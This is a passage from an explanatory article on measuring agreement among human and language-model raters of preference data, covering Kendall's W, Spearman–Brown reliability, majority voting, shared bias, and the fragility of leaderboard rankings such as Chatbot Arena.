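Legendre's own data show that pooling judges after a significant result can mislead badly when they don't share a standard. He treated 35 species of mite as judges, each ranking 70 soil cores from the edge of a lake by its abundance in them. W was 0.069, with a p-value of 0.0001. He followed Siegel's suggestion and pooled all 35 species into one index by adding up their abundances, but environmental conditions explained only 13% of the variation in that index. Four clustering methods then found the same two groups of species. The environment explained 73% of the variation in an index of 20 species from the larger group, and 30% in an index of 8 species from the smaller group. The larger group's index fell as the soil got wetter and the smaller group's rose, so pooling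 them had hidden much of the pattern. The arithmetic would be the same for two groups of people who wanted different things from a model.

The test can't check the second premise either, because shared mistakes, such as the bias towards longer outputs mentioned earlier, also make W significant. Duplicate answers can do the same. Suppose a developer uses five language models as raters, gets the same five rankings as before, and asks each model again. If every model gives the same ranking the second time and the developer enters the results as ten raters, W is still 0.296. But the statistic doubles to 8.88 and the p-value falls to about 0.03, so the data look significant even though the repeats added no information.

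Using different models doesn't fully solve this. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that, on average, pairs from a set of 38 models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks more often than chance would predict. The excess was about half as large among the pairs whose writing was least alike, by a measure based on file compression, as among the pairs whose writing was most alike. These were questions with right answers, so the result may not carry over exactly to preferences, but it makes independence a poor default assumption for a panel of models.

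A significant result is some evidence for the third premise, since it suggests that at least some outputs differ enough to detect. This evidence doesn't cover every pair of outputs, as the case of the hundred raters shows.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on what kind of errors raters make. Suppose three of five raters give the order ABC and two give BCA. The rank sums are 9, 8 and 13, which puts B first. But if raters are equally likely to reverse any pair, and get each pair right more often than not, the most probable true order is the one that contradicts the fewest pairwise choices, called the Kemeny order. Here it is ABC, which puts A ahead of B because three of the five raters did. The rank-sum order is often a reasonable estimate, but a significant W doesn't show that it is the best one.

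### A non-significant result

The five raters' p-value of 0.22 means that random rankings would spread the rank sums at least this far about 22% of the time. It isn't the probability that the raters have no shared preference. They may well have one that the panel is too small to detect. For panels of five drawn at random from the hundred raters above, the Friedman statistic would average about 4.0. The average for random rankings is 3, and a significant result requires about 7.8. Most such panels would therefore not give a significant result, even though the full hundred leave almost no doubt that the rankings aren't random.

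One dissenter can also hide agreement among the other raters. Without the fifth rater, the statistic is 10.2, which is significant. But the developer shouldn't report that p-value as if there had been only four raters from the start, because dropping the rater who disagrees most will raise W even in random data.

Larger groups can cancel each other out in the same way. If fifty people rank the outputs ABCD and fifty rank them DCBA, every rank sum is 250, the statistic is 0 and the p-value is 1. The test detects only positive agreement across the whole panel, so two opposed camps, each unanimous, produce a lower statistic than random rankings usually would. In one of Legendre's simulations, ten judges included three small groups that agreed internally. The overall test nearly always detected this agreement when the groups were unrelated to each other, but failed to detect it when their rankings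 were negatively correlated.

### Testing one rater at a time

Legendre's solution is to test each rater after the overall test. The computer shuffles only one rater's ranks and recalculates W many times. If the rater agrees with the others, shuffling usually lowers W. If not, it makes little difference or raises W. The p-value is again the share of W values at least as large as the observed one. This is equivalent to testing the rater's average correlation with the rest of the panel, and it requires one test per rater instead of one for every pair. Because there are still several tests, Legendre recommends adjusting the p-values with Holm's method, a standard correction. The R package vegan implements the procedure, and its documentation page, *Kendall coefficient of concordance*, lists each rater's average correlation among the results.

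One rater's ranks have only 24 possible orders, so the exact p-values for the five raters are easy to work out. Each of the first four gets 4/24, or 0.17. The fifth gets 1, because every other order would have agreed with the panel at least as well. The fifth rater also stands out as the dissenter in the average correlations, which are −0.90 for that rater and between 0.35 and 0.40 for the other four.

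None of these p-values is significant, and none could be after Holm's correction, because the smallest possible value with four outputs is 1/24, which the correction would multiply by five. To make significance possible, a developer could have raters rank more outputs, or shuffle a rater's ranks within each of many prompts and combine the results.

The tests also don't show why a rater differs from the panel. A high p-value could come from someone who clicked at random, misread the scale or had different preferences. The tests don't show how many groups there are, either. When Legendre simulated two unrelated groups of ten judges, the tests showed that members of both groups agreed with at least one other judge, but not which group each judge belonged to. He recommends first clustering the judges by their correlations, then testing each cluster separately.

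Skipping that step risks discarding minorities with consistent preferences. Another simulation had 25 judges: one group of ten, two groups of five, and five judges who ranked at random. Judges within each group agreed with each other and tended to disagree with the other groups. The single-judge tests gave significant results for the group of ten but not for either group of five. A developer who kept only the raters with significant results would have discarded both smaller groups along with the five random judges.

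## Why a pooled ranking can be reliable when raters are not

The hundred raters in the last section agreed with each other slightly less than the five did, but their aggregate ranking much better predicts the ranking another panel of the same size would produce. Individual raters' quirks can move an output up or down, so in a large panel they mostly cancel, while any preference the raters share adds up.

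### The Spearman–Brown formula

Suppose a developer draws two panels of $m$ raters from the same population and has both rank the same outputs. The reliability of the aggregate is the correlation between the two panels' rank sums. It follows from the sum that linked W to the average correlation between raters, $r$. If $Q$ is the sum of squares of one rater's adjusted ranks, the expected spread of each panel's rank sums is

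$$S=mQ\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

To find the correlation, multiply the two panels' deviations output by output and add up the products. Each of the $m$ raters in one panel pairs with each of the $m$ raters in the other, which gives $m^2$ terms of average size $Qr$. Nobody sits on both panels, so no rater pairs with themselves. Dividing by the spread gives

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{m^2Qr}{mQ\,[1+(m-1)r]}=\frac{mr}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

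Charles Spearman and William Brown each published this formula in 1910, and psychologists use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions. Since $1+(m-1)r$ equals $mW$, the reliability is also the average correlation divided by W:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{r}{W}=\frac{mW-1}{(m-1)W}.$$

The table holds the correlation between raters at 0.10 and changes only the size of the panel.

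| Raters | Expected W | Reliability of the aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.145 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.109 | 0.92 |

Adding raters lowers W but improves the aggregate ranking, so a developer who chose the panel with the highest W would get the worst of the three rankings.

For the panels in the earlier sections, the formula gives a reliability of 0.56 for the first five raters (W = 0.36), 0.41 for the five with one reversed ranking (W = 0.296) and 0.90 for the hundred (W = 0.09). Solving it for $m$ gives the number of raters needed for a reliability of $R$:

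$$m=\frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}.$$

If the average correlation between raters is 0.10, it takes 36 raters for the pooled ranking to reach a reliability of 0.80 and 81 to reach 0.90. With a correlation of 0.30, 21 raters are enough for 0.90.

Reliability also depends on the Friedman statistic, because $mW$ is that statistic divided by $n-1$. For a large panel, reliability is close to $1-(n-1)/\chi^2_F$. A result that only just reaches significance therefore implies a reliability of about 0.62 with four outputs, but about 0.26 with fifty. This means a ranking can pass the Friedman test and still be a poor predictor of how a new panel would rank the outputs.

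With so few raters and outputs, the estimate of 0.41 is very rough, and the true reliability could easily be zero. If W is below $1/m$, the formula gives a negative number, which is best read as no evidence of reliability.

Reliability, like W, depends on which outputs are ranked. Adding the very bad output E to the first section's rankings raises reliability from 0.56 to 0.88.

Reliability is also different from the probability that a new panel would produce the same order. With a hundred raters, the mean ranks of neighbouring outputs differ by 0.30, with a standard error of 0.18. If those are the true differences, a new panel of a hundred would reverse any given pair of neighbours about 5% of the time and produce an order other than A, B, C, D about 15% of the time.

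### k-rater reliability

Researchers often pool their raters' answers but report only how well individual raters agreed. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that when a dataset's users all work with the averaged ratings, the reliability that matters is that of the averages. They define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between two independent sets of pooled ratings, with $k$ raters behind each pooled rating.

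Wong and Paritosh tested the idea on WordSim-353, a list of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity of meaning on a ten-point scale. Researchers use only the average of the 13 ratings when they test whether software can judge how alike two words are. Wong and Paritosh collected the ratings again, twice, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with the original instructions and 13 ratings per pair each time. Their only deliberate change was to limit how many pairs each worker could rate, whereas the original 13 people had each rated all 353.

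They used two new sets of ratings to measure reliability directly. They drew $k$ ratings per word pair from each set, averaged them, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the two lists of averages. Alpha was 0.574 with one rating per pair and 0.940 with 13.

Most developers can't afford to collect everything twice, so Wong and Paritosh also tried methods that need only one set of ratings:

- The bootstrap makes an artificial second dataset by redrawing each word pair's ratings at random, with replacement. It gave 0.943 for 13 ratings, close to the 0.940 they had measured.
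- The intraclass correlation, a reliability measure for numerical ratings, has one version for single ratings and another for averages. Across panel sizes, the version for averages followed the measured values closely.
- The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a larger panel from the reliability of single ratings. Wong and Paritosh gave it only two ratings per word pair, and its predictions still followed the measured values up to 13 raters, a direct measurement of which takes 26 ratings per pair.

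For the original WordSim ratings, the intraclass correlation was 0.590 for a single rating and 0.950 for the average of 13, and the bootstrap gave 0.953.

This is good evidence that the formula works on real ratings, but the conditions were fairly favourable. The correlation between raters was near 0.6, far above the 0.10 in the table, and a list of 353 word pairs can range from near-synonyms to unrelated words. Preference data also often consist of votes for one output or the other, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for the reliability of a majority vote. They recommend reporting both agreement between individuals, which describes the labelling process, and k-rater reliability, which describes the data that people use. They leave open whether the usual cut-offs for agreement should apply to pooled ratings.

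Some researchers report the reliability of both single and averaged ratings. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had language models explain in one sentence what a speaker in an interview meant. Four trained evaluators divided up 60 of these sentences so that three of them rated each one for accuracy, nuance and coherence on a five-point scale. The reliability of a single rating was 0.545 for accuracy and 0.492 for both nuance and coherence. Averaging three ratings raised these figures to 0.782 and 0.744, which the researchers judged good enough to use.

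The higher figures, 0.782 and 0.744, follow from the lower ones. This version of the intraclass correlation has the Spearman–Brown formula built in, and applying that formula to 0.545 and 0.492 with three raters gives exactly the higher figures. They may also be too high, because the version Han and colleagues chose ignores consistent differences in how strict raters are. That is harmless when the same people rate everything, but in their study different trios rated different sentences, so a sentence could score badly because it drew stricter raters.

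### Majorities and a single pair

The same argument applies to two outputs and a vote between them. Suppose one output is better and each rater, judging independently, picks it with probability $p$. The majority of an odd number of raters is then right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m}\binom{m}{k}p^k(1-p)^{m-k}.$$

The Marquis de Condorcet made this argument about juries in 1785. If $p$ is above one half, the majority is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

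| Each rater is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 | Raters needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% | about 270 |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% | about 65 |
| 70% | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% | about 15 |

Raters can agree barely more often than chance and still produce a reliable majority. Two people who are each right 60% of the time agree on only 52% of pairs, yet a majority of 101 such people is almost always right. At 55% accuracy, two raters agree on 50.5% of pairs.

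The table shows smaller gains for panels of the size that developers usually pay for. Five raters improve on one by only eight percentage points when each is right 60% of the time, and by four points when each is right 55% of the time. The number of raters needed to reach a given accuracy grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between each rater's accuracy and 50%, so reaching 95% would take about 6,800 raters who are each right 51% of the time.

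For preferences, the meaning of "right" may be unclear. If "right" means the choice that most of the population would make, then $p$ is the population's win rate for the more popular output. This is above one half by definition unless the population splits evenly, and a larger panel is more likely to match the majority. If "right" means that the output is more accurate or more useful, $p$ is not guaranteed to be above one half.

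### Shared bias

Suppose that A is the better answer but B is longer, and 60% of raters prefer B for its length. Each rater is right 40% of the time, and adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. The majority in a panel of five is right 32% of the time, and in a panel of 101 only 2% of the time.

A bias that affects only some pairs is harder to notice. Suppose raters are right 65% of the time on four-fifths of pairs, and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the worse output is longer. Their average accuracy is still 60%, and majorities of five are still right about 68% of the time, as in the table. But majorities of 101 are right only 80% of the time instead of 98%, and adding more raters will not raise that figure, because large panels get nearly all of the remaining fifth wrong.

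The Spearman–Brown formula can't separate shared judgment from shared bias, since both make raters' rankings correlate. Suppose quality accounts for 5% of the variance in each rater's ranking, length for another 5%, and personal noise for the other 90%, with quality and length unrelated. The correlation between raters is 0.10, and the reliability of a panel of a hundred is 0.92, as before. But the panel's aggregate ranking has a correlation of only 0.68 with quality, and even an unlimited panel would reach only 0.71. If quality accounted for the whole 10%, the panel of a hundred would reach 0.96. The reliability of 0.92 is correct in both cases, because a new panel from the same population would give much the same ranking. In the first case, though, this is partly because the new panel would share the preference for length.

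Another kind of dependence between raters does make the reliability figure itself wrong. The formula assumes that two raters on the same panel are no more alike than two raters on different panels. This is false if panel members see each other's answers, or if some of the "raters" are copies. For example, the formula gives 0.74 instead of 0.41 for the last section's five language models when the developer enters their repeated answers as ten raters.

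If a large panel is sampled at random and its raters work independently, its ranking will be repeatable with other large panels from the same population. To treat the ranking as a measure of quality, a developer also needs reason to think the raters don't share a bias, and reliability statistics can't provide that evidence. To check for a shared length bias, for example, the developer can have raters compare outputs of equal length and see whether the ranking changes.

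### Ranking systems and ranking outputs

So far, every calculation has been about outputs to a single prompt. Researchers also pool judgments over many prompts to rank whole systems, such as language models or search engines, and low agreement does much less harm to those rankings.

Suppose people prefer system X to system Y in 55% of cases, and a researcher collects one vote on each of 1,000 prompts. X will win a majority of the votes about 99.9% of the time. The researcher can rank the systems with confidence but still has only one person's opinion on which output was better for each prompt.

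The two kinds of ranking even call for different ways of spending the same money. With $P$ prompts and $m$ raters on each, the variance of the estimated gap between two systems is

$$\frac{1}{P}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{m}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much the true gap differs from prompt to prompt and $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$ how much raters differ on the same prompt. More prompts shrink both terms, and more raters shrink only the second. If each judgment costs the same, the best way to rank systems is to put one rater on each prompt and cover as many prompts as possible. The same plan is the worst one for ranking the outputs to a particular prompt.

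The ranking of models in Han and colleagues' study doesn't separate the quality of the models from the difficulty of their prompts. Each of the five models had 12 sentences in the rated sample, all about different interview excerpts. The two lowest models averaged 3.58 and 3.48 out of 5. One of them may have had harder excerpts, and adding raters for the same sentences wouldn't have corrected for that.

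The best-known evidence that system rankings remain stable when raters disagree comes from research on search engines. To compare search systems, researchers choose a set of topics, have an assessor mark which documents are relevant to each topic, and score the systems on how high they place the relevant documents. Critics objected that relevance is a matter of opinion, so the results might depend on who did the marking. Ellen Voorhees tested this at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs an annual evaluation of search systems called TREC, and reported the results in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*.

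Three assessors judged documents for each topic from the fourth TREC. One had written the topic, and the other two came from the same pool, which had 14 members according to NIST. Voorhees measured agreement between two assessors by overlap, the number of documents both called relevant divided by the number at least one called relevant. The other two assessors' overlaps with the topic's author were 0.421 and 0.494.

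Even these figures overstate agreement. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reports that the second and third assessors saw a sample of at most 200 relevant and 200 irrelevant documents per topic. The sample contained about 91% of the documents that the topic's author had judged relevant but only about 14% of the others, so it left out many documents that a new assessor might have judged relevant. Extending the estimates to all the judged documents gives overlaps of 0.295 and 0.350.

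Voorhees then ranked the competing systems repeatedly, each time with a different mix of the three assessors' judgments across 48 topics. The average Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings was 0.938. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so on average two rankings agreed on the order of about 97% of system pairs. NIST lists similar results for other query sets, scoring measures and types of assessor, and for group judgments in place of individual ones.

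In her slides for *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees stresses that a system's absolute score changes with the assessor and that only comparisons between systems are stable. A strict assessor lowers every system's score, which doesn't change their order. An unusual judgment on one document helps some systems and hurts others, but different systems benefit on the next topic, so these effects tend to cancel out over many topics.

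This works only if assessors' quirks don't favour particular systems. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* mentions an exception from legal search, where people had put a lot of manual work into some of the entries and correcting the assessors' errors changed the relative scores a good deal. In such cases, the comparison can depend on whether the assessors share the views of the people who prepared an entry.

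In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment with modern systems. Eight retrieval researchers, two per query, graded short passages on a four-point scale for 43 search queries from 2019. The queries came without any description of what the searcher wanted. Agreement was worse than in the older work, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) between 0.17 and 0.28. The system rankings still had an average tau of 0.879 when the new judgments replaced the original ones, and 0.897 when the researchers mixed old and new.

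Parry and colleagues also found that some systems, mostly ones that used large language models or learned from them, moved considerably in the ranking under the new judgments. They scored the human annotators as if they were search systems, and the annotators' combined grades earned 0.81 out of 1 against the original judgments. The best recent systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Most of the ranking was sound, but these scores were so close that the researchers could no longer use the data to tell the best systems apart from people who simply read the queries differently.

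A stable system ranking isn't evidence that the individual comparisons behind it are reliable, which matters for training because training depends on the order of outputs to each prompt. For example, InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 doesn't show how reliable the labellers' judgement of any one pair is.

### Stable overall, fragile at the top

Kendall's tau gives every pair of systems equal weight, so it can be high even when two rankings disagree about the best systems. The 2012 reanalysis covered 33 systems from the fourth TREC, or 528 pairs. If a new set of assessors reversed the order of the best six systems and changed nothing else, only 15 pairs would flip, and tau would be 0.943, slightly above Voorhees's average.

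*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests public rankings of language models for this kind of weakness. The best known is Chatbot Arena, where visitors send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer, and the platform fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, the researchers needed to delete two to change which model came first. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

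Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models, deleted the votes that contributed most, and fitted the Bradley–Terry model again, because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long. The second fit confirms each reversal the search finds, but the search can miss others. The two votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by one of the two leading models to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such votes have an unusually large effect because a vote moves a model's score in proportion to how far it departs from the predicted result. A leading model's score therefore falls much more after a loss to a very weak model than after a loss to a near-equal.

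Deleting the two most damaging votes is very different from drawing a new sample of voters. If X beats Y by 5,100 votes to 4,900, the lead is about two standard errors, yet deliberately deleting 201 of X's votes, or 2% of the total, would reverse it. Enough chosen deletions can reverse nearly any ranking, so the number needed is what matters. A lead that disappears after deleting two votes out of 57,477 is far smaller than sampling error, and the two models are better described as tied.

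A few results can determine which competitor ranks first even when there are no raters to disagree. When the same check was run on 109,892 professional basketball games, where the score decides the winner, removing 17 games changed the top team. The cause in both cases is a small gap between the leaders. Huang and colleagues, who ran the check, found that the order of two models was easier to reverse when their scores were closer.

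A ranking's reliability can be almost perfect even when the order of its top two systems is close to chance. Suppose nine systems have true scores of 1 to 9, a tenth has 9.01, and the pooled score of each system has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reliability of the ranking is 0.999, because the spread of true scores is much larger than the error. But a fresh panel would put the tenth system first only 53% of the time. A single reliability figure averages over gaps of very different sizes, so a developer can learn little from it about the smallest ones. That matters most to someone who wants only the best of several models or outputs.

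The study's ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written two-part tasks with expert judges, was much sturdier. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 judgments, or 2.74%, to change the leader. They suggest that the experts and the careful questions explain the difference, but their own results make the experts a less likely explanation. When a language model did the judging instead, changing the leader required removing 1.67% of the judgments on MT-bench and 0.018% on Chatbot Arena, so most of the difference remained without human experts. MT-bench also compared only six models, which makes a near-tie for first place less likely.

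Confidence intervals offer only partial protection. Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking based on them, in which models with overlapping intervals can share a place. But Huang and colleagues found platforms on which the intervals put one model alone in first place, and removing a small fraction of the votes was enough to change that.

Permanently deleting the influential votes could discard sincere judgments, since a weak model does sometimes give the better answer. A language model that the researchers used as a judge found both of the Chatbot Arena votes untypical of what most users would choose. In MIT's *Study* (2026), a news article about the work, the senior author Tamara Broderick suggests that such voters may have clicked on the wrong answer or not paid attention, but she adds that nobody can know. A developer who removes votes because they are surprising makes the same mistake as one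 who drops the rater who disagrees most.

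## Noise, near-ties and opposed groups

The hundred raters in the last two sections gave A, B, C and D rank sums of 205, 235, 265 and 295. Those totals would arise if 65 raters gave the order ABCD and the other 35 gave the reverse, DCBA. A developer who trained on the aggregate order would then teach the model the opposite of what 35 people want. But a hundred raters who all lean slightly towards ABCD and make many mistakes can produce the same totals, and in that case training on the aggregate order would not go against anyone's settled preference.

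### Different panels with the same W

Suppose every rater on a noisy panel has a 30% chance of giving the order ABCD and otherwise ranks at random. A's expected mean rank is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 2.05, and the same calculation gives 2.35, 2.65 and 2.95 for B, C and D. Apart from sampling error, the noisy panel has the same mean ranks as the divided panel, whose raters split 65 to 35.

W, the Friedman statistic and the estimated reliability depend only on the rank sums and the numbers of raters and outputs, so they are the same for both panels, at 0.09, 27 and 0.90. Pairwise comparisons don't distinguish the panels either. On the divided panel, the more popular output wins every pair by 65 to 35. On the noisy panel, it wins 30% of the time through the shared order and half of the remaining 70% by chance, for a total of 65%. A Bradley–Terry model would give the outputs the same scores in both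 cases, and a developer whose data don't record who made each comparison couldn't tell the panels apart.

The two panels differ in their complete rankings. The divided panel contains only two orders. On the noisy panel, about 33 raters give ABCD and about three give each of the other 23 orders, including DCBA. Real opposed groups don't split this cleanly, because their members also make mistakes.

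The divided panel's ranking is also very repeatable. A new panel of a hundred raters, drawn from a population split 65 to 35, would reverse the order less than once in a thousand times. But the ranking doesn't represent the 35% of people who prefer the opposite order.

Near-ties are a third cause of low agreement. If outputs A and B differ by a comma, careful raters will split about 50 to 50. Raters will also split evenly between a detailed output and a brief one if half of them want detail and half want brevity. W for the two outputs is close to zero in both cases. Ranking a near-tie in the wrong order does almost no harm, whereas either order of the detailed and brief outputs disappoints half the raters. Training the raters better may reduce noise, but it won't help them agree on a near-tie.

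Asking raters how strongly they prefer an output helps to distinguish near-ties, which should attract answers such as "slightly better", from opposed groups, which should produce strong preferences in both directions. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers compared the same 600 pairs of app screens and marked each winner as "better" or "much better". Pairs of designers agreed 72% of the time on forms, where they also used "much better" most, but only 54% to 57% of the time on screens such as login pages and media players. Across 20 types of screen, agreement had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of strong preferences, so much of the disagreement arose where designers saw little difference. However, one designer used "much better" or "much worse" for almost every pair while another hardly ever did, so a strong preference from one person may equal a mild one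 from another.

### Five designers and four image generators

Zhu and colleagues tried to separate noise from opposed groups in the *TASTE* data before training a model on the data. Four image generators (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) made posters, logos and similar designs from the same prompts. One panel of five professional designers judged the designs' appearance on five criteria, and a second panel of five judged how well the designs followed the prompt on four. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts. The designers didn't know which generator had made which image, and the researchers turned each designer's pairwise choices into a ranking.

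They then calculated the average Kendall's tau between designers and checked for majority cycles. A cycle occurs when most designers prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so the majority preferences have no consistent order.

| Criterion | Average tau | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance: overall preference | 0.159 | 15.0% |
| Appearance: mood and tone | 0.147 | 12.5% |
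| Appearance: visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 8.7% |
| Appearance: colour harmony | 0.103 | 13.8% |
| Appearance: typography | 0.119 | 7.5% |
| Brief: overall preference | 0.163 | 15.0% |
| Brief: colour accuracy | 0.144 | 11.3% |
| Brief: spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 15.0% |
| Brief: typography | 0.224 | 6.2% |
| Random rankings | 0 | 21.1% |

Agreement was weak. Krippendorff's alpha for the overall-preference rankings was about 0.19, which implies a W of roughly a third, close to the 0.36 for the five raters in the first section. But the designers weren't ranking at random. They were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance, and the researchers' tests rejected random ranking for every criterion, with p-values below one in ten billion.

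For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew panels of the same size from older datasets. Average tau was 0.144 for people ranking kinds of sushi, 0.216 for people rating films and 0.302 for raters comparing photo-style images from four good generators. The designers agreed about as much as the sushi and film panels did. They agreed most on whether an image rendered the requested text correctly, a question with something close to a right answer, and least on colour harmony.

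Zhu and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the cycle rates, that all the designers shared a weak order with individual noise on top. All nine rates are below the rate for random rankings, four of them significantly so. Across all criteria, there were 84 cycles in 720 prompts, compared with about 152 expected from random rankings. The researchers reasoned that groups with different tastes would produce more cycles than random rankings do, so they ruled out such groups for every criterion.

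### Why few cycles don't exclude opposed groups

Two opposed groups produce no cycles. If three designers want ABCD and two want DCBA, the three win every pair, so the majority's order is ABCD. The same is true of any two orders on a panel with an odd number of raters, because the larger group always wins.

It takes at least three groups to push the rate of cycles above chance, and their orders must be rotations of one another, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. If a population is split equally among these three orders, a panel of five drawn from it has a cycle 37% of the time, compared with 7% for five random rankings of three outputs. The low rates in the table are good evidence against a pattern like this, but not against two groups with opposite preferences.

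Voting theorists have studied this problem more generally. They use the term "impartial culture" for the assumption that every possible order is equally likely, which is how Zhu and colleagues modelled random raters. The main result of Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, is that cycles are most likely under this assumption. Rotating groups are an exception, but most systematic departures from random ranking make cycles rarer as a panel grows. Both shared orders and opposed groups therefore usually fall below the 21% rate.

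Opposed groups are especially unlikely to produce cycles when they disagree along a single scale. Suppose designs range from plain to ornate, and everyone prefers designs closer to their own favourite point on that scale. Their orders are then called single-peaked, and their votes don't form cycles, even though people at the two ends want opposite orders. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, describe 1969 simulations by Niemi in which the majority was more likely to have a consistent order when more voters had single-peaked orders.

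All nine average taus in the table are positive, which rules out a panel split three against two with exactly reversed orders on every prompt, since its average would be −0.2. But a panel split four against one in the same way would have an average of +0.2 and no cycles. The real panels didn't split this consistently, as only 36.1% of pairs divided four to one. Still, each panel had a designer who stood out. One designer on the appearance panel was in the pair of designers that disagreed most on all five criteria, and one on the other panel was in that pair on three of four. These two people may have been careless or may have had different tastes, and the cycle test can't distinguish between these explanations. The weak shared order remains a plausible account of most of the data, but the study hasn't ruled out a dissenting minority.

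### What a model's accuracy shows

Predictability is a more direct test of whether raters share anything. No model can predict random choices on new prompts better than chance, so if a model beats chance, the raters' choices contain some pattern that recurs across raters or prompts.

Zhu and colleagues trained a small neural network on top of an existing model that reads images and text. The network picked the same winner as the majority of the five designers on 61.1% of validation pairs, compared with 49.9% to 54.3% for nine models trained on other data. This is some evidence of a shared preference, but the researchers don't describe how they separated the training pairs from the validation pairs. If pairs from one prompt appeared in both sets, the network had already been trained on some of the validation images. Zhu and colleagues also chose the best of several network designs by validation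 score, which makes the 61.1% somewhat optimistic. The simpler designs reached about 58%.

The network's accuracy also barely rises when more of the designers agree. It was 65.3% on unanimous pairs, 60.0% on four-to-one pairs and 60.2% on three-to-two pairs. A model that had learned what designers agree on should do far better when all five agree, and Zhu and colleagues were surprised that the network didn't.

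They compare the 61.1% with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1% and conclude that the network is about 13 points short of a human designer. The ceiling is the average share of the panel that voted with the majority, so each designer's own vote helps decide the majority that the designer is supposed to match. Five people choosing at random would score 68.75% by this measure. (One of the study's tables gives 62.5%, but the vote distribution in its appendix gives 68.75%.) A second ceiling, 76.7%, assumes a perfect score on unanimous and four-to-one pairs and 50% on the rest. Random votes would produce 68.75% there too, although nobody could predict them more than half the time.

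A fairer comparison is between one designer's choice and the majority choice of the other four, with ties counted as half. The study doesn't report this, but its vote splits are enough to calculate it.

| Split among all five | Share of pairs | Held-out designer matches the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 30% |

The last row is 30% because removing one of the three designers in the majority leaves a two–two tie, which counts as half a match, while removing one of the two in the minority leaves a three-to-one majority against that designer. The weighted average is about 60%, and the same calculation gives 50% for random raters. A majority of five is slightly more stable than a majority of four, so another designer might match it about 62% of the time. By this comparison, the network does roughly as well as a designer.

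A model can exceed even 62%, because it can average out mistakes that a single person makes. On the noisy panel of a hundred, a rater agrees with the majority of five others on 58% of pairs. A model that always answered according to the order ABCD would agree with that majority 76% of the time. But the divided panel gives the same two figures, because its pairs also split 65 to 35. A model's accuracy at predicting majorities can therefore show that raters share a preference, but not whether the people who disagree with that preference are mistaken or want something else.

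To find that out, a researcher can check whether a model predicts choices better when it takes into account who made them. Peng and colleagues, who had 20 designers, took a model that scores screen designs and fine-tuned it on one designer's 360 training examples. It predicted that designer's other choices better than a model trained on all 7,200 examples. Random mistakes wouldn't carry over to new screens, so individual designers must have had stable tastes, or at least stable habits. The result doesn't show that they formed distinct groups.

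Thirteen of the designers also explained their choices on 106 pairs on which opinion had split almost evenly. Some wanted sparse screens and others dense ones, and they also disagreed about dark colours and decorative images. These explanations are consistent with the success of the personal models, though people can invent such reasons after the fact. The evidence makes Zhu and colleagues' advice against modelling separate tastes look premature, but it doesn't refute them directly, since app screens aren't posters.

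A much larger project found less benefit from knowing who the rater was. *The State of HUMAINE*, from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, describes 50,769 votes by members of the public in the UK and US. For each vote, a person talked to two anonymous AI models and chose the better one. Predictive models given the conversations were right about these choices roughly 66% of the time, however the researchers built them. Adding information about the rater hardly improved accuracy, and neither did looking for groups of people with different preferences.

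Near-ties explain part of this limit. The measured difference in quality was more than twice as large when the vote was easy to predict as in the close cases, which accounted for most of the errors. Prolific doesn't call the other 34% noise, and notes that finding out whether it is would take a study in which people judge the same pair twice. The figure alone isn't enough to tell, because very different mixtures of clear winners and toss-ups can produce the same figure, just as they can produce the same average agreement rate.

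The two projects may conflict less than they appear to. Prolific's 23,707 participants cast about two votes each, which gave a model very little data for learning any one person's taste, whereas Peng and colleagues had hundreds of choices per designer. Prolific's participants also each had their own conversations, so no two people judged the same pair and nobody can measure how often they would have agreed.

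The participants did have consistent judging habits. Some usually preferred the winner in every respect, while others often accepted a trade-off, such as a friendlier answer that accomplished less. Participants who had judged in one of these ways were 2.7 times as likely to do so again as chance would predict. Age, country, education and ethnicity accounted for only about 1% of the differences, so a developer who looks for opposed groups by comparing age groups or countries could easily miss them.

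### Asking the same rater twice

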